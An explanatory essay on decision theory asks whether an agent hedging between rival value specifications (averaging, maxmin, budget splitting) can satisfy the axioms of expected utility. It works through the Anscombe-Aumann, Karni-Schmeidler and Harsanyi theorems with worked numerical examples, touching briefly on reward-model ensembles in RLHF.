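# Can an agent that hedges between rival value specifications satisfy the axioms of expected utility?

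## Expected utility, value specifications and three kinds of hedging

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. The theory usually takes these numbers as given, but an agent may have two or more rival accounts of what is good, each with its own numbers, and no way to find out before acting which is correct. Such an agent has reason to hedge, or to choose so that things go tolerably whichever account is correct. Whether it can hedge and still satisfy the axioms of expected utility depends on how it hedges.

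### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

The theory ranks lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with known probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the holder has a 50% chance of winning $100, a 30% chance of winning $300 and a 20% chance of winning $200. A utility function u assigns every outcome a real number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If a lottery L has outcomes x1 to xn with probabilities p1 to pn, its expected utility is

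EU(L) = p1·u(x1) + p2·u(x2) + … + pn·u(xn).

For an agent whose utility equals dollars, the lottery above has an expected utility of 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, so the agent prefers it to a certain $170.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions an agent's preferences between lotteries must meet for a utility function to represent them. Modern statements of their result list four axioms.

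Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept when comparing two investment portfolios, but harder when comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

Transitivity requires that if an agent ranks lottery A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee violates transitivity. That person would pay a little for each swap to a preferred drink and end up with the original drink and less money, a predicament decision theorists call a money pump.

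Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A mixture gives one lottery with a known probability and the other otherwise. This means no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it. Many people who say they would accept no risk of death for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

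Under the independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, but a coin toss will decide the destination. On tails the traveller goes to Cardiff, and on heads to whichever of the other two cities they named beforehand. They should still name Bangkok, because tails leads to Cardiff whichever city they name.

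Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Suppose the traveller likes Cardiff best and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 0.75 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam's is 1 and Cardiff's is 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

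The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. An agent may reach its ranking by any method, but the ranking either fits a single utility function or breaks at least one axiom. The same test applies to an agent with several candidate utility functions.

### Agents with more than one value specification

A value specification is a utility or reward function that might be the correct one. The agent's credence in a specification is the probability it assigns to that specification being correct. Ranking lotteries by the expected value of a single specification, v1, satisfies the four axioms, because it is expected utility maximisation with u = v1. Any conflict with the axioms must therefore come from how the agent combines v1 with its rivals.

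Designers of AI systems face the problem when they do not know which reward function is right. To train a language model from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model contains errors, and training tends to produce answers that exploit them. Some developers therefore fit several reward models and combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use one formula to derive three existing ways of combining them: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a harsher method, which trains against a worst-case reward recomputed at every iteration.

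People face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, imagines someone with a single pill that can relieve either another person's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain. This person knows all the relevant facts about the two pains but not how much animal welfare matters morally. An AI system may face the same uncertainty when it has to choose, and Anthropic wants its model Claude to show good judgment "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

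To compare different rules on the same options, suppose an agent has a credence of one half in each of two specifications, v1 and v2. An option's value profile lists its expected value under v1 and then under v2. Option A has the profile (5, 0) and option B has (0, 5). Option C is a compromise at (3, 3), and option D is a worse compromise at (2, 2). A, B and C come from a 2015 post by Jessica Taylor on AI systems designed to have little impact. The agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, which has an expected value of ½·5 + ½·0 = 2.5 under v1 and the same under v2.

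| Option | Value under v1 | Value under v2 | Average at equal credences | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair toss between A and B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last two columns correspond to averaging, which ranks options by the credence-weighted mean of their values, and maxmin, which ranks them by their lowest expected value. C ranks highest under both. No lottery over the four options would do better under either rule, because no option averages more than 3 and a lottery's lowest expected value cannot exceed its average.

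The example assumes that a unit of value under v1 is worth as much as a unit under v2, which the axioms do not guarantee. Doubling every v2 number would not change how v2 ranks lotteries, but B would then average 5 and C 4.5, so an agent that averages would choose B instead of C.

### Compromise, split budgets and coin tosses

Writers on these questions use the word "hedging" for at least three different things.

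One kind of hedging is choosing a compromise, an option that may be best under no specification but is acceptable under all of them. The model is a medical case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through with numbers. A physician has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. One will bring partial relief, worth 90. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely, worth 100, and the other will kill the patient, worth −100, but the physician cannot tell which is which. Each of those two has an expected utility of 0, so the physician should prescribe the drug that brings partial relief, despite knowing that one of the others is better. Jackson's physician is unsure about facts, but C compares with A and B much as the partial-relief drug compares with the other two.

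Philosophers use "moral hedging" to mean considering how much is at stake under each theory as well as how probable the theory is. The contrasting policy, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the most probable theory and ignore the rest. With credences of 0.51 in v1 and 0.49 in v2, this policy selects A, while averaging still favours C by 3 to 2.55. Averaging selects the hedge, C, only while the credence in v1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, it makes the same choice as My Favourite Theory. Maxmin selects C whatever the credences are.

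Choosing C is consistent with the axioms. At equal credences, averaging means maximising the expected value of a single function, u = ½v1 + ½v2, and any agent that does this satisfies all four axioms.

Another form of hedging is to split a budget. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a donor, Jane, torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should fund both, in proportion to her credence in each theory, and call this response Proportionality.

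How a split compares with A and B depends on whether spending has diminishing returns. Here A means spending all the money on the project that v1 recommends, and B means spending it all on the project that v2 recommends. If the first half of the money achieves more than the second, say 3 units of value out of 5, an even split has the profile (3, 3). This is option C, and at equal credence it has a higher average than A or B. If every dollar achieves the same amount, an even split gives (2.5, 2.5), which averages the same as A or B. If returns are constant and the credence in v1 rises to 0.6, Proportionality yields (3, 2), which averages 2.6, while A averages 3. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, likewise treats diminishing returns as one factor in whether an agent unsure of its reward function should stake everything on the most likely candidate.

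A split can also be much worse than a compromise. In another case that Kaczmarek and colleagues describe, ten giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking either shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other. If the agent blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If it divides the bricks between the shafts, every animal dies. The agent is evenly torn between a theory on which a canary's life counts for as much as a giraffe's and one on which it counts for a quarter as much. The first theory recommends blocking the canaries' shaft and the second the giraffes', so dividing the bricks puts some towards each recommendation but achieves nothing on either theory. Calculated from the number of survivors, blocking neither shaft has the profile (18, 9), meaning that it is worth 18 on the first theory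 and 9 on the second. Averaging favours this compromise, which scores 13.5, against 12.5 for saving the canaries and 10 for saving the giraffes. Maxmin favours saving the giraffes, whose profile of (10, 10) has the highest minimum. The paper's table gives the compromise as (16, 8), which does not match the number of survivors and would put saving the canaries first under averaging.

Economists also use "hedging" for a preference for mixing, which means strictly preferring a mixture of two equally ranked options to either of them. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with an agent that ranks two bets equally, each on a different event, where the two events cannot both happen. A third bet pays half the prize if either event occurs. It "hedges" the first two because the agent no longer needs to care which event occurs. If value specifications can be treated as states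 of the world, as in the framework of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, option A resembles a bet that pays 5 if v1 is correct, and B resembles one that pays 5 if v2 is. The coin toss is then the hedge. An agent that dislikes uncertainty ranks the hedge at least as high as the original bets. An agent that maximises expected utility does too, because it ranks all three equally, so the two agents differ only if the first strictly prefers the hedge.

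Without C, the example shows this difference. Under averaging, A, B and the toss each score 2.5 and D scores 2, so the agent is indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing A or B. Under maxmin, A and B score 0, D scores 2 and the toss scores 2.5, so the agent strictly prefers to toss. The toss guarantees only an expected value, because once the coin has landed the agent holds either A or B, and one of the specifications gives that option 0.

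The strict preference conflicts with independence. Maxmin ranks A and B equally, so independence requires them to rank equally after each is mixed half and half with B. Mixing A with B gives the coin toss, and mixing B with itself gives B, but maxmin scores the toss 2.5 and B 0. The lowest-score rule for reward models, as Hahami and colleagues describe it, avoids this conflict because it takes the minimum separately for each answer that the language model might give. If A and B are two such answers, each scores 0, and so does a policy of tossing a coin between them.

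Choosing a compromise and splitting a budget do not directly contradict independence, since neither involves a mixture, but they can do so indirectly. Suppose that only A, B and D are available and a cautious agent strictly prefers D to both A and B, as maxmin recommends. Some utility function fits that preference. But independence then requires the agent to prefer D to a coin toss between A and B as well. The toss is worth 2.5 under both v1 and v2, while D is worth 2, so the agent can keep independence only by turning down an option that both specifications rank higher.

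## Treating value specifications as states of the world

Option A is worth 5 if v1 is correct and nothing if v2 is, so choosing it looks like betting on v1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that every probability is known, but an agent is not given the probability that a value specification is correct. The theory of bets can supply that probability by deriving it from the agent's preferences. Using the theory here means treating v1 and v2 as states of the world, like rain and sunshine.

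### Anscombe and Aumann's theorem

In 1963 Anscombe and Aumann combined a horse race, where spectators must judge each horse's chances, with a roulette wheel, whose chances everyone knows. Each horse that might win corresponds to a state of the world, and exactly one state is actual. An act assigns a lottery to every state, so the winning horse determines which roulette bet the agent holds. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) describe an act that gives its holder an umbrella with probability 1/2 if it rains and 1/3 if it does not. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries within each state.

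A common modern statement of the theorem has five axioms. Weak order requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts, and continuity and independence apply to acts as they did to lotteries. Non-triviality requires the agent to strictly prefer at least one act to another. The fifth axiom, monotonicity, has no counterpart in von Neumann and Morgenstern's list. It requires the agent to rank act f at least as high as act g if, in every state, it ranks the lottery f yields at least as high as the lottery g yields. Ranking two lotteries means ranking the constant acts that yield them in every state.

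An agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the agent ranks acts by

V(f) = Σ p(s)·u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states, p(s) is the agent's probability for state s, and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f assigns to s. The probabilities are unique, and u is unique except for its zero and unit.

*Subjective Probability*, an appendix on the theorem, explains how to find the probabilities using two lotteries, one better than the other. Acts are scored on a scale where getting the better lottery in every state scores 1 and getting the worse one in every state scores 0. The probability of a state is then the score of an act that yields the better lottery in that state and the worse one in all the others. Under the axioms, every such pair of lotteries gives the same probabilities. The appendix's version of the axioms also requires the agent to be indifferent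 between spinning the wheel before the race and spinning it afterwards.

### Testing the axioms

Now let the states be v1 and v2, and let the outcomes A, B, C and D be what physically happens when the agent chooses each option. Every option is then a constant act, because choosing A leads to outcome A whichever specification is correct. The coin toss is also constant, since it yields the same lottery between A and B in both states. The framework also contains acts that vary with the state, including one I will call the matching act, which yields A if v1 is correct and B if v2 is correct, so it is worth 5 either way.

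Non-triviality holds, since both specifications rank C above D. Weak order would fail if v1 and v2 were too different for the agent to compare A and B, and continuity would fail if a specification gave one value absolute priority over another, but neither is true here. Independence is compatible with uncertainty about values, because an agent that averages over the specifications satisfies it. An agent that uses maxmin violates independence, but it would also do so if the states were ordinary ones, such as which horse wins a race.

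Even an agent that averages violates monotonicity. At equal credences, it scores C at 3 and A and B at 2.5 each, so it ranks C above both. The matching act yields A if v1 is correct and B if v2 is correct, so monotonicity requires the agent to rank C at least as high as the matching act. But the agent ranks the matching act higher, because that act is worth 5 under both specifications and C is worth 3 under both. A maxmin agent violates monotonicity in the same way.

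The conflict arises because monotonicity compares outcomes by the agent's overall ranking, even in a state where v1 is correct and only v1's ranking matters. It assumes state-independence, meaning that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur. This is often reasonable for cash prizes at a horse race, but rival value specifications disagree about how to rank outcomes. The Pareto condition instead uses each specification's own ranking. If every specification ranks one option at least as high as another, the agent must too, and it must rank that option strictly higher if any specification does. Both v1 and v2 rank the matching act above C, so an agent that prefers C to A and to B cannot satisfy both monotonicity and the Pareto condition.

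Without monotonicity, the method for finding probabilities can give absurd answers. Suppose the averaging agent uses C as the better lottery and A as the worse. C scores 3, A scores 2.5, and an act that yields C if v1 is correct and A if v2 is correct scores 1.5. If we rescale the scores so that A is 0 and C is 1, the act is at −2, so the probability of v1 would have to be −2 and that of v2 would be 3. With C and D as the two lotteries, the same method gives v1 and v2 a probability of one half each.

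### Amounts of value as prizes

One repair is to redescribe the outcomes as amounts of value. Option A is then no longer constant, since it yields 5 if v1 is correct and 0 if v2 is. C is constant because it yields 3 in both states, and the matching act is constant because it yields 5 in both. More value is better in either state, so monotonicity now favours the matching act over C.

Leonard Savage made a similar move to defend his 1954 theory, in which acts assign outcomes to states without a roulette wheel. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) discusses his example of a woman who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before a picnic. She does not know whether the picnic will be near water or a tennis court. The value of owning a racquet depends on the location, so Savage described the outcomes as experiences, such as a swim with friends.

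This repair assumes that the value specifications share a common scale. If every v2 number were doubled, C would be worth 3 in one state and 6 in the other, so it would no longer be constant. If the agent's preferences stay the same and the doubled numbers are taken as the true amounts of value, its credences become 2/3 and 1/3 instead of one half each. The agent must therefore fix the scale before it can use the theorem to find its credences.

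Even with a common scale, the theorem does not require averaging. It yields some utility function over amounts of value, which could be the square root. An agent with that function prefers 2 units for certain to an even chance of 5 or 0, since √2 is about 1.41 and half of √5 is about 1.12. It would have this preference even if it were certain that v1 was correct, although v1 ranks the gamble higher. The Pareto condition rules out preferring the 2 units in that case.

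### State-dependent utility

The alternative is to keep the physical outcomes and let their utility vary with the state. Riedener gives the example of choosing between hiking and reading on an afternoon when it may rain. In Savage's theory, utility depends on the outcome alone, so hiking in the rain and hiking in the sun must be different outcomes. The agent then has to rank an act that leads to a hike in the rain even if the sun is shining. With state-dependent utility, hiking can be a single outcome with one utility in rain and another in sunshine. Likewise, A can have a utility of 5 in v1 and 0 in v2.

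Without monotonicity, Anscombe and Aumann's framework supports a weaker theorem. As *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* states it, a ranking satisfies weak order, continuity and independence if and only if it follows

W(f) = Σ w_s(f(s)),

with a separate function w_s for each state. This formula contains no probabilities. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, obtain a state-dependent version of Savage's theory by dropping one of his axioms, P4. In Hill's wording of that axiom, a preference for betting on one event over another must not depend on the stakes.

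The missing probabilities create an identification problem. For an agent that averages, w_1 is the credence in v1 multiplied by v1's numbers, and we can infer only this product from the agent's preferences. A credence of 0.5 in v1 with its numbers doubled gives the same w_1 as a credence of 1 with the original numbers. Only the ratio of the weights on v1 and v2 affects choices, and credences must add up to 1, so doubling v1's numbers at equal credences has the same effect as keeping the original numbers with credences of 2/3 in v1 and 1/3 in v2.

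Suppose Ines thinks v1 and v2 are equally likely and uses the original numbers. Tom thinks v2 is three times as likely as v1, but that three times as much is at stake if v1 is correct.

| | Ines: value profile | Ines: average | Tom: value profile | Tom: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences in v1 and v2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | | 0.25 and 0.75 | |
| A | (5, 0) | 2.5 | (15, 0) | 3.75 |
| B | (0, 5) | 2.5 | (0, 5) | 3.75 |
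| C | (3, 3) | 3 | (9, 3) | 4.5 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2 | (6, 2) | 3 |

Tom's average for every act and mixture in the framework is 1.5 times Ines's, so the two never disagree about what to choose. Using C and D to find their probabilities gives one half for v1 in both cases, although Tom's credence in v1 is one quarter. Riedener describes the same ambiguity in ethics. Someone who gives total utilitarianism considerable weight may think it probable, or may have some credence in a version whose inflated value function makes choosing the best option matter very much.

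Ines and Tom can still learn despite the ambiguity. Evidence that is twice as likely if v1 is correct than if v2 is doubles the ratio of their credences, so the ratio of their weights goes from 1:1 to 2:1 for both of them. Wakker and Zank also note that Bayesian updating is possible without prior probabilities. But some rules use credences and ignore scale. My Favourite Theory would have Tom choose B and leave Ines with a tie, while Proportionality would have Ines split a budget evenly and Tom put three quarters of it towards v2's project. Hill gives a further reason to separate beliefs from values. Public decisions often take factual judgements from one group, such as climate experts, and values from another.

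### Karni and Schmeidler's theorem

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, use a second ranking to separate credence from scale. This ranking is over lotteries on state-outcome pairs, which specify how likely each state is as well as what happens in it. Their example is a football fan choosing between watching a game at the stadium and watching it on television. If the forecast gives a 15% chance of rain, going to the stadium becomes a lottery with a 15% chance of watching in the rain and an 85% chance of watching in good weather. The fan can rank such lotteries before hearing the forecast, for instance by deciding to stay home unless the chance of rain is below 10%.

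If this ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it follows

U(a) = Σ a(s, x)·u(s, x),

where a(s, x) is the probability that lottery a gives to state s together with outcome x. The utility function u is unique except for its zero and unit. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with pairs in place of outcomes. Because the lotteries already contain the probabilities, u reflects only how good the outcomes are in each state.

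A consistency axiom links this ranking to the ranking of ordinary acts. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) formulates it as a requirement that the two rankings agree within each state. Once u is known, the ranking of ordinary acts reveals the agent's credences, which are unique as long as every state contains some outcome that is better than another. The method therefore cannot measure a credence in a moral theory on which all outcomes are equally good, because the agent's choices would be the same whatever that credence was.

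The second ranking distinguishes Ines from Tom. One act yields C if v1 is correct and D if v2 is, and another does the reverse. If v1 and v2 are each given probability one half, Ines scores both acts at 2.5 and is indifferent, while Tom prefers the first by 5.5 to 4.5. Tom is indifferent only when v1 is given probability one quarter. He is also indifferent when no probabilities are given, so his own credence in v1 must be one quarter.

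Riedener applies the method to someone deciding whether to become a vegan. This person is unsure whether animal welfare counts as much as human welfare, as standard utilitarianism holds, or half as much, as a species-weighted version holds. The person first imagines that each theory has a probability of one half. If a death that occurs only if the standard theory is true then seems exactly as bad as one that occurs only if the weighted theory is true, human welfare has the same value on both theories. The person then drops the imagined probabilities. If two deaths that occur only if the standard theory is true now seem exactly as bad as one that occurs only if the weighted theory is true, the person's credence is 1/3 in the standard theory and 2/3 in the weighted theory. Suppose that becoming a vegan raises animal welfare by w and lowers human welfare by w/2. This is worth w/2 on the standard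 theory and 0 on the weighted theory, so its expected value is w/6 and the person should become a vegan. Riedener's argument that people should average in this way also relies on the Pareto condition.

It is unclear what a given probability for a moral theory could be. Riedener suggests imagining that God picked the true theory with a quantum randomising device. Karni and Schmeidler defend their second ranking by noting that people's actions sometimes change the probabilities of states. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probability distribution of their lifespan. This defence fails for moral theories, because no action makes a moral theory more likely to be true. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) links actual preferences to preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution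 over states. This approach still requires the agent to consider probabilities it does not face.

### Acts that are not available

The theorems also face the domain problem, because they require preferences over acts that most agents can never choose. There are 16 acts that assign one of four outcomes to each of two specifications. An agent that cannot find out which specification is correct can choose only the four constant acts, and the matching act is among the other 12.

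Savage's theory has the reverse problem, because in his examples the varying acts are ordinary and the constant acts are strange. Gaifman and Liu discuss his case of a man making an omelette, who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. Adding it produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins all the eggs if it is rotten. A constant act would have to produce a six-egg omelette even from a rotten egg. When value specifications are the states and physical events are the outcomes, constant acts are the agent's ordinary options.

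Savage's defence was to describe outcomes so fully that their value no longer depended on the state. Gaifman and Liu reply that this does not make constant acts easier to imagine, since Jane would have to enjoy a swim with her friends while sitting on the beach with a racquet. They also reject using sums of money as the outcomes, because much of the theory's appeal is that it can evaluate other things. Aumann wrote to Savage in January 1971, and his letter was later printed as an appendix to a paper on state-dependent preferences. Riedener describes Savage's stance on the problem as unapologetic.

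Gaifman and Liu show that, for problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes, Savage's theory needs only two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally. If the outcomes are amounts of value, C and D meet this requirement. But the agent must still rank acts such as getting C if v1 is correct and D if v2 is, even though it cannot choose such an act without evidence about values.

Riedener accepts that such acts are unnatural but argues that they are possible. A demon could build a button that benefits a human being if a speciesist theory is true and an animal if utilitarianism is true. Some judgements about such acts are easy. The matching act is better than C, for example, because both specifications rank it higher. Judgements precise enough to distinguish a credence of 1/3 from one of 0.4 are much harder, and we cannot check them against any actual choice. Riedener's argument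 is about which acts a person should judge better, so the button need not exist, but the person must have reliable judgements about pressing it.

The matching act can be available to an agent that gets evidence about values. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI assistant serving a person whose utility function only that person knows. The assistant learns about the function from the person's preferences and can then act, do nothing or defer to the person. If the person knows whether v1 or v2 is correct and chooses accordingly, deferring leads to A under v1 and B under v2, which is the matching act. Less reliable evidence is less useful. Following a signal that is right 60% of the time under either specification has the profile (3, 3), the same as C, and a signal that is right half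 the time is no better than a coin toss.

An agent without such evidence could refuse to rank unavailable acts and consider only lotteries over A, B, C and D. If it averages, it then has the same preferences as an agent with a single value specification whose numbers are those averages, so its credences cannot be inferred from its ranking. Maxmin still violates independence under this restriction, because A, B and the coin toss between them are all available.

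## Averaging over value specifications

An agent that ranks options by their credence-weighted mean expected utility across value specifications satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, however many specifications it considers possible. This is because a weighted mean of expected utilities is itself the expected value of a single utility function. John Harsanyi and Stefan Riedener proved that, under the Pareto condition, an agent that satisfies the axioms must rank options by some weighted sum of the specifications' utilities.

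### The mean utility function

Let p_i be the agent's credence in specification v_i, and let L(x) be the probability that lottery L gives to outcome x. An agent that averages gives L the score

Σ_i p_i · Σ_x L(x)·v_i(x) = Σ_x L(x) · Σ_i p_i·v_i(x).

The average of L's expected values under the specifications equals L's expected value under a single function, the mean utility function v̄(x) = Σ p_i·v_i(x). In symbols, Σ p_i E[v_i] = E[Σ p_i v_i], which holds because the two sides contain the same terms in a different order. The agent therefore maximises the expected value of v̄, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it satisfies the axioms. With a credence of 0.7 in v1, for example, v̄ is 3.5 for A, 1.5 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D.

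Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) prove the same result for language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For any probability distribution over reward functions, a model's average reward equals its reward under the mean of those functions. A developer who trains a language model on the average score of five reward models could replace them with a single reward model that outputs that average.

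An averaging agent thus behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of v̄, so disagreement between the specifications has no effect of its own. At equal credences, an outcome worth 6 under v1 and 0 under v2 counts as much as an outcome worth 3 under both.

The equivalence has two limits. The algebra assumes that L(x) is the same whichever specification is correct, so it does not cover the matching act, which yields A if v1 is correct and B if v2 is. The equivalence also lasts only until the agent learns something about values. If the agent learns that v1 is correct, it switches from C to A, while an agent certain of v̄ would not switch.

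### Why the axioms lead to a weighted sum

An agent can satisfy the axioms without averaging. It could maximise v1 and ignore v2, or maximise a function unrelated to either. The Pareto condition excludes both policies. For example, an agent that ignores v2 violates the condition because it is indifferent between the profiles (3, 3) and (3, 2), although v2 ranks the first higher and v1 ranks them equally.

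In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved a theorem about societies that also applies to an agent with several value specifications. If each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the preferences that guide choices for society satisfy them too, and a Pareto condition links the two, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual utility functions. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted that one should add up people's well-being.

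One of the many proofs economists have published starts with the value profiles of all the available lotteries. Mixing two lotteries averages their profiles, so the profiles form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. For A, B, C and D this set is a four-sided figure with corners at (5, 0), (3, 3), (0, 5) and (2, 2). By the Pareto condition, the agent ranks two lotteries with the same profile equally, so its utility for a lottery depends only on the profile. Since the agent satisfies the axioms, its utility for a mixture is the corresponding average of its utilities for the parts. Any such function on a convex set must have the form w1·v1 + w2·v2 plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking. Both weights must be positive, because the agent must prefer a lottery that is better under one specification and no worse under the other.

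A related result needs fewer assumptions about the agent. *A fungibility theorem* considers someone who is torn between several utility functions and has no overall one yet. Suppose this person chooses an option, and any option that does better under one of these functions does worse under another. *Proof of fungibility theorem* uses the convex set of profiles to show that the chosen option maximises some weighted sum of the functions, with non-negative weights. Even a maxmin agent's choice from a single menu can therefore look like averaging.

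Maxmin differs from averaging with fixed weights when the available options change. If the agent can choose only A, B or a lottery between them, maxmin selects a fair coin toss, which fits equal weights. If A is replaced with an option worth (10, 0), maxmin selects that option with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, which guarantees an expected value of 3⅓ under both specifications. This choice fits only a weight of 1/3 on v1 and 2/3 on v2. No fixed pair of weights fits both choices, and an agent that satisfies the axioms and the Pareto condition needs a fixed pair.

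Harsanyi's weights need not be credences. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) point out in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* that the weights are abstract coefficients with no probabilistic interpretation. An agent with equal credences in v1 and v2 could give v1 nine times as much weight as v2 and still meet all of Harsanyi's premises.

Riedener addresses this with the Expected Value Theorem, which Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, proves using Karni and Schmeidler's theorem on state-dependent utility. The premises are as follows:

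- Each moral theory's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms, and each theory ranks at least one lottery above another.
- The agent has one ranking for its actual credences and another for prospects that come with stated probabilities for the theories. Both satisfy the four axioms, and the agent is not indifferent between all options.
- The two rankings are consistent within each theory.
- The agent's ranking of prospects with stated probabilities satisfies the Pareto condition.

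The agent therefore ranks one option at least as high as another if and only if the first option's expected value across the theories, Σ p_i·G_i, is at least as high as the second's. Here p_i is the agent's credence in theory i, and G_i is the option's expected value according to that theory.

As in the vegan example, Riedener compares differences in value across theories by how much they count in the agent's ranking when the theories are equally probable. Averaging follows from the axioms and the Pareto condition, not from this definition alone. For example, a maxmin ranking violates independence, and no choice of scales can turn it into a weighted sum. In *Uncertain Values*, a review of Riedener's later book on the subject, Gustafsson (2024) likewise describes the book's main goal as an axiomatic argument for maximising expected value.

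A defender of My Favourite Theory might use the less probable theory only to break ties. This satisfies the Pareto condition but violates continuity, as Riedener shows with credences of 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose three options have the profiles (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), with the favoured theory's value listed first. The tie-breaking rule ranks them in that order, so continuity requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the middle one. But a mixture that gives the best option with probability p is worth p on the favoured theory, while the middle option is worth 1, so the mixture is worse for every p below 1.

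### How much hedging survives

Averaging permits compromises such as C, and it can also recommend splitting a budget. Suppose an agent spends a share x of its money on the project that v1 favours and the rest on the project that v2 favours. Each project has diminishing returns, with v1 = √x and v2 = √(1 − x). If the credence in v1 is 0.7, the agent maximises

0.7·√x + 0.3·√(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little money from one project to the other gains nothing, so 0.7/√x = 0.3/√(1 − x). Squaring and rearranging gives x = 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. The agent spends 84% of its money on v1's project and scores 0.76, compared with 0.70 if it spent everything there.

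The split depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. With constant returns, v1 = x and v2 = 1 − x, the agent spends everything on v1's project, and would even if its credence in v1 were 0.51. With logarithmic returns, where every doubling of a project's funds adds the same amount of value, the best share for v1's project is exactly 0.7. Averaging then gives the same split as Proportionality, the rule that divides a budget according to credence. Maxmin gives an even split in all three cases, and would at any credence strictly between 0 and 1.

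An averaging agent therefore splits its budget because of diminishing returns, just as an agent certain of v̄ would. It has no preference for mixing, because it is indifferent between two equally ranked options and any lottery over them.

### Breaking Pareto or breaking independence

An agent that wants more protection than averaging provides might build caution into its utility function by scoring each outcome at the lowest value any specification gives it, then maximising the expected score. This satisfies all four axioms because it maximises the expected value of min(v1, v2). The agent could instead use maxmin, which calculates an option's expected value under each specification and then takes the lowest. The two methods give different results when C is unavailable.

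| Option | Value profile | Average | Minimum for each outcome | Minimum for the whole option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 5) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair toss between A and B | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Taking the minimum for each outcome gives the toss a score of 0, because A and B are each worth 0 under one of the specifications. The agent chooses D, although the toss is worth 2.5 and D is worth 2 under both v1 and v2. The agent satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition.

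Maxmin selects the toss, as the Pareto condition requires here, but violates independence. In other cases it also violates the Pareto condition. For example, it scores both (5, 0) and (4, 0) at 0, although the first is better under v1 and the two are equal under v2.

Milder forms of caution, such as taking square roots instead of minimums, run into the same problem. If the agent takes the square root of each outcome's value before averaging, it again chooses D over the toss, although both specifications rank D lower. If it takes the square root of each expected value instead, the toss scores √2.5, or about 1.58, while A and B each score only about 1.12, so the agent strictly prefers to mix them. Harsanyi's theorem implies that only a weighted sum can satisfy all the axioms and the Pareto condition.
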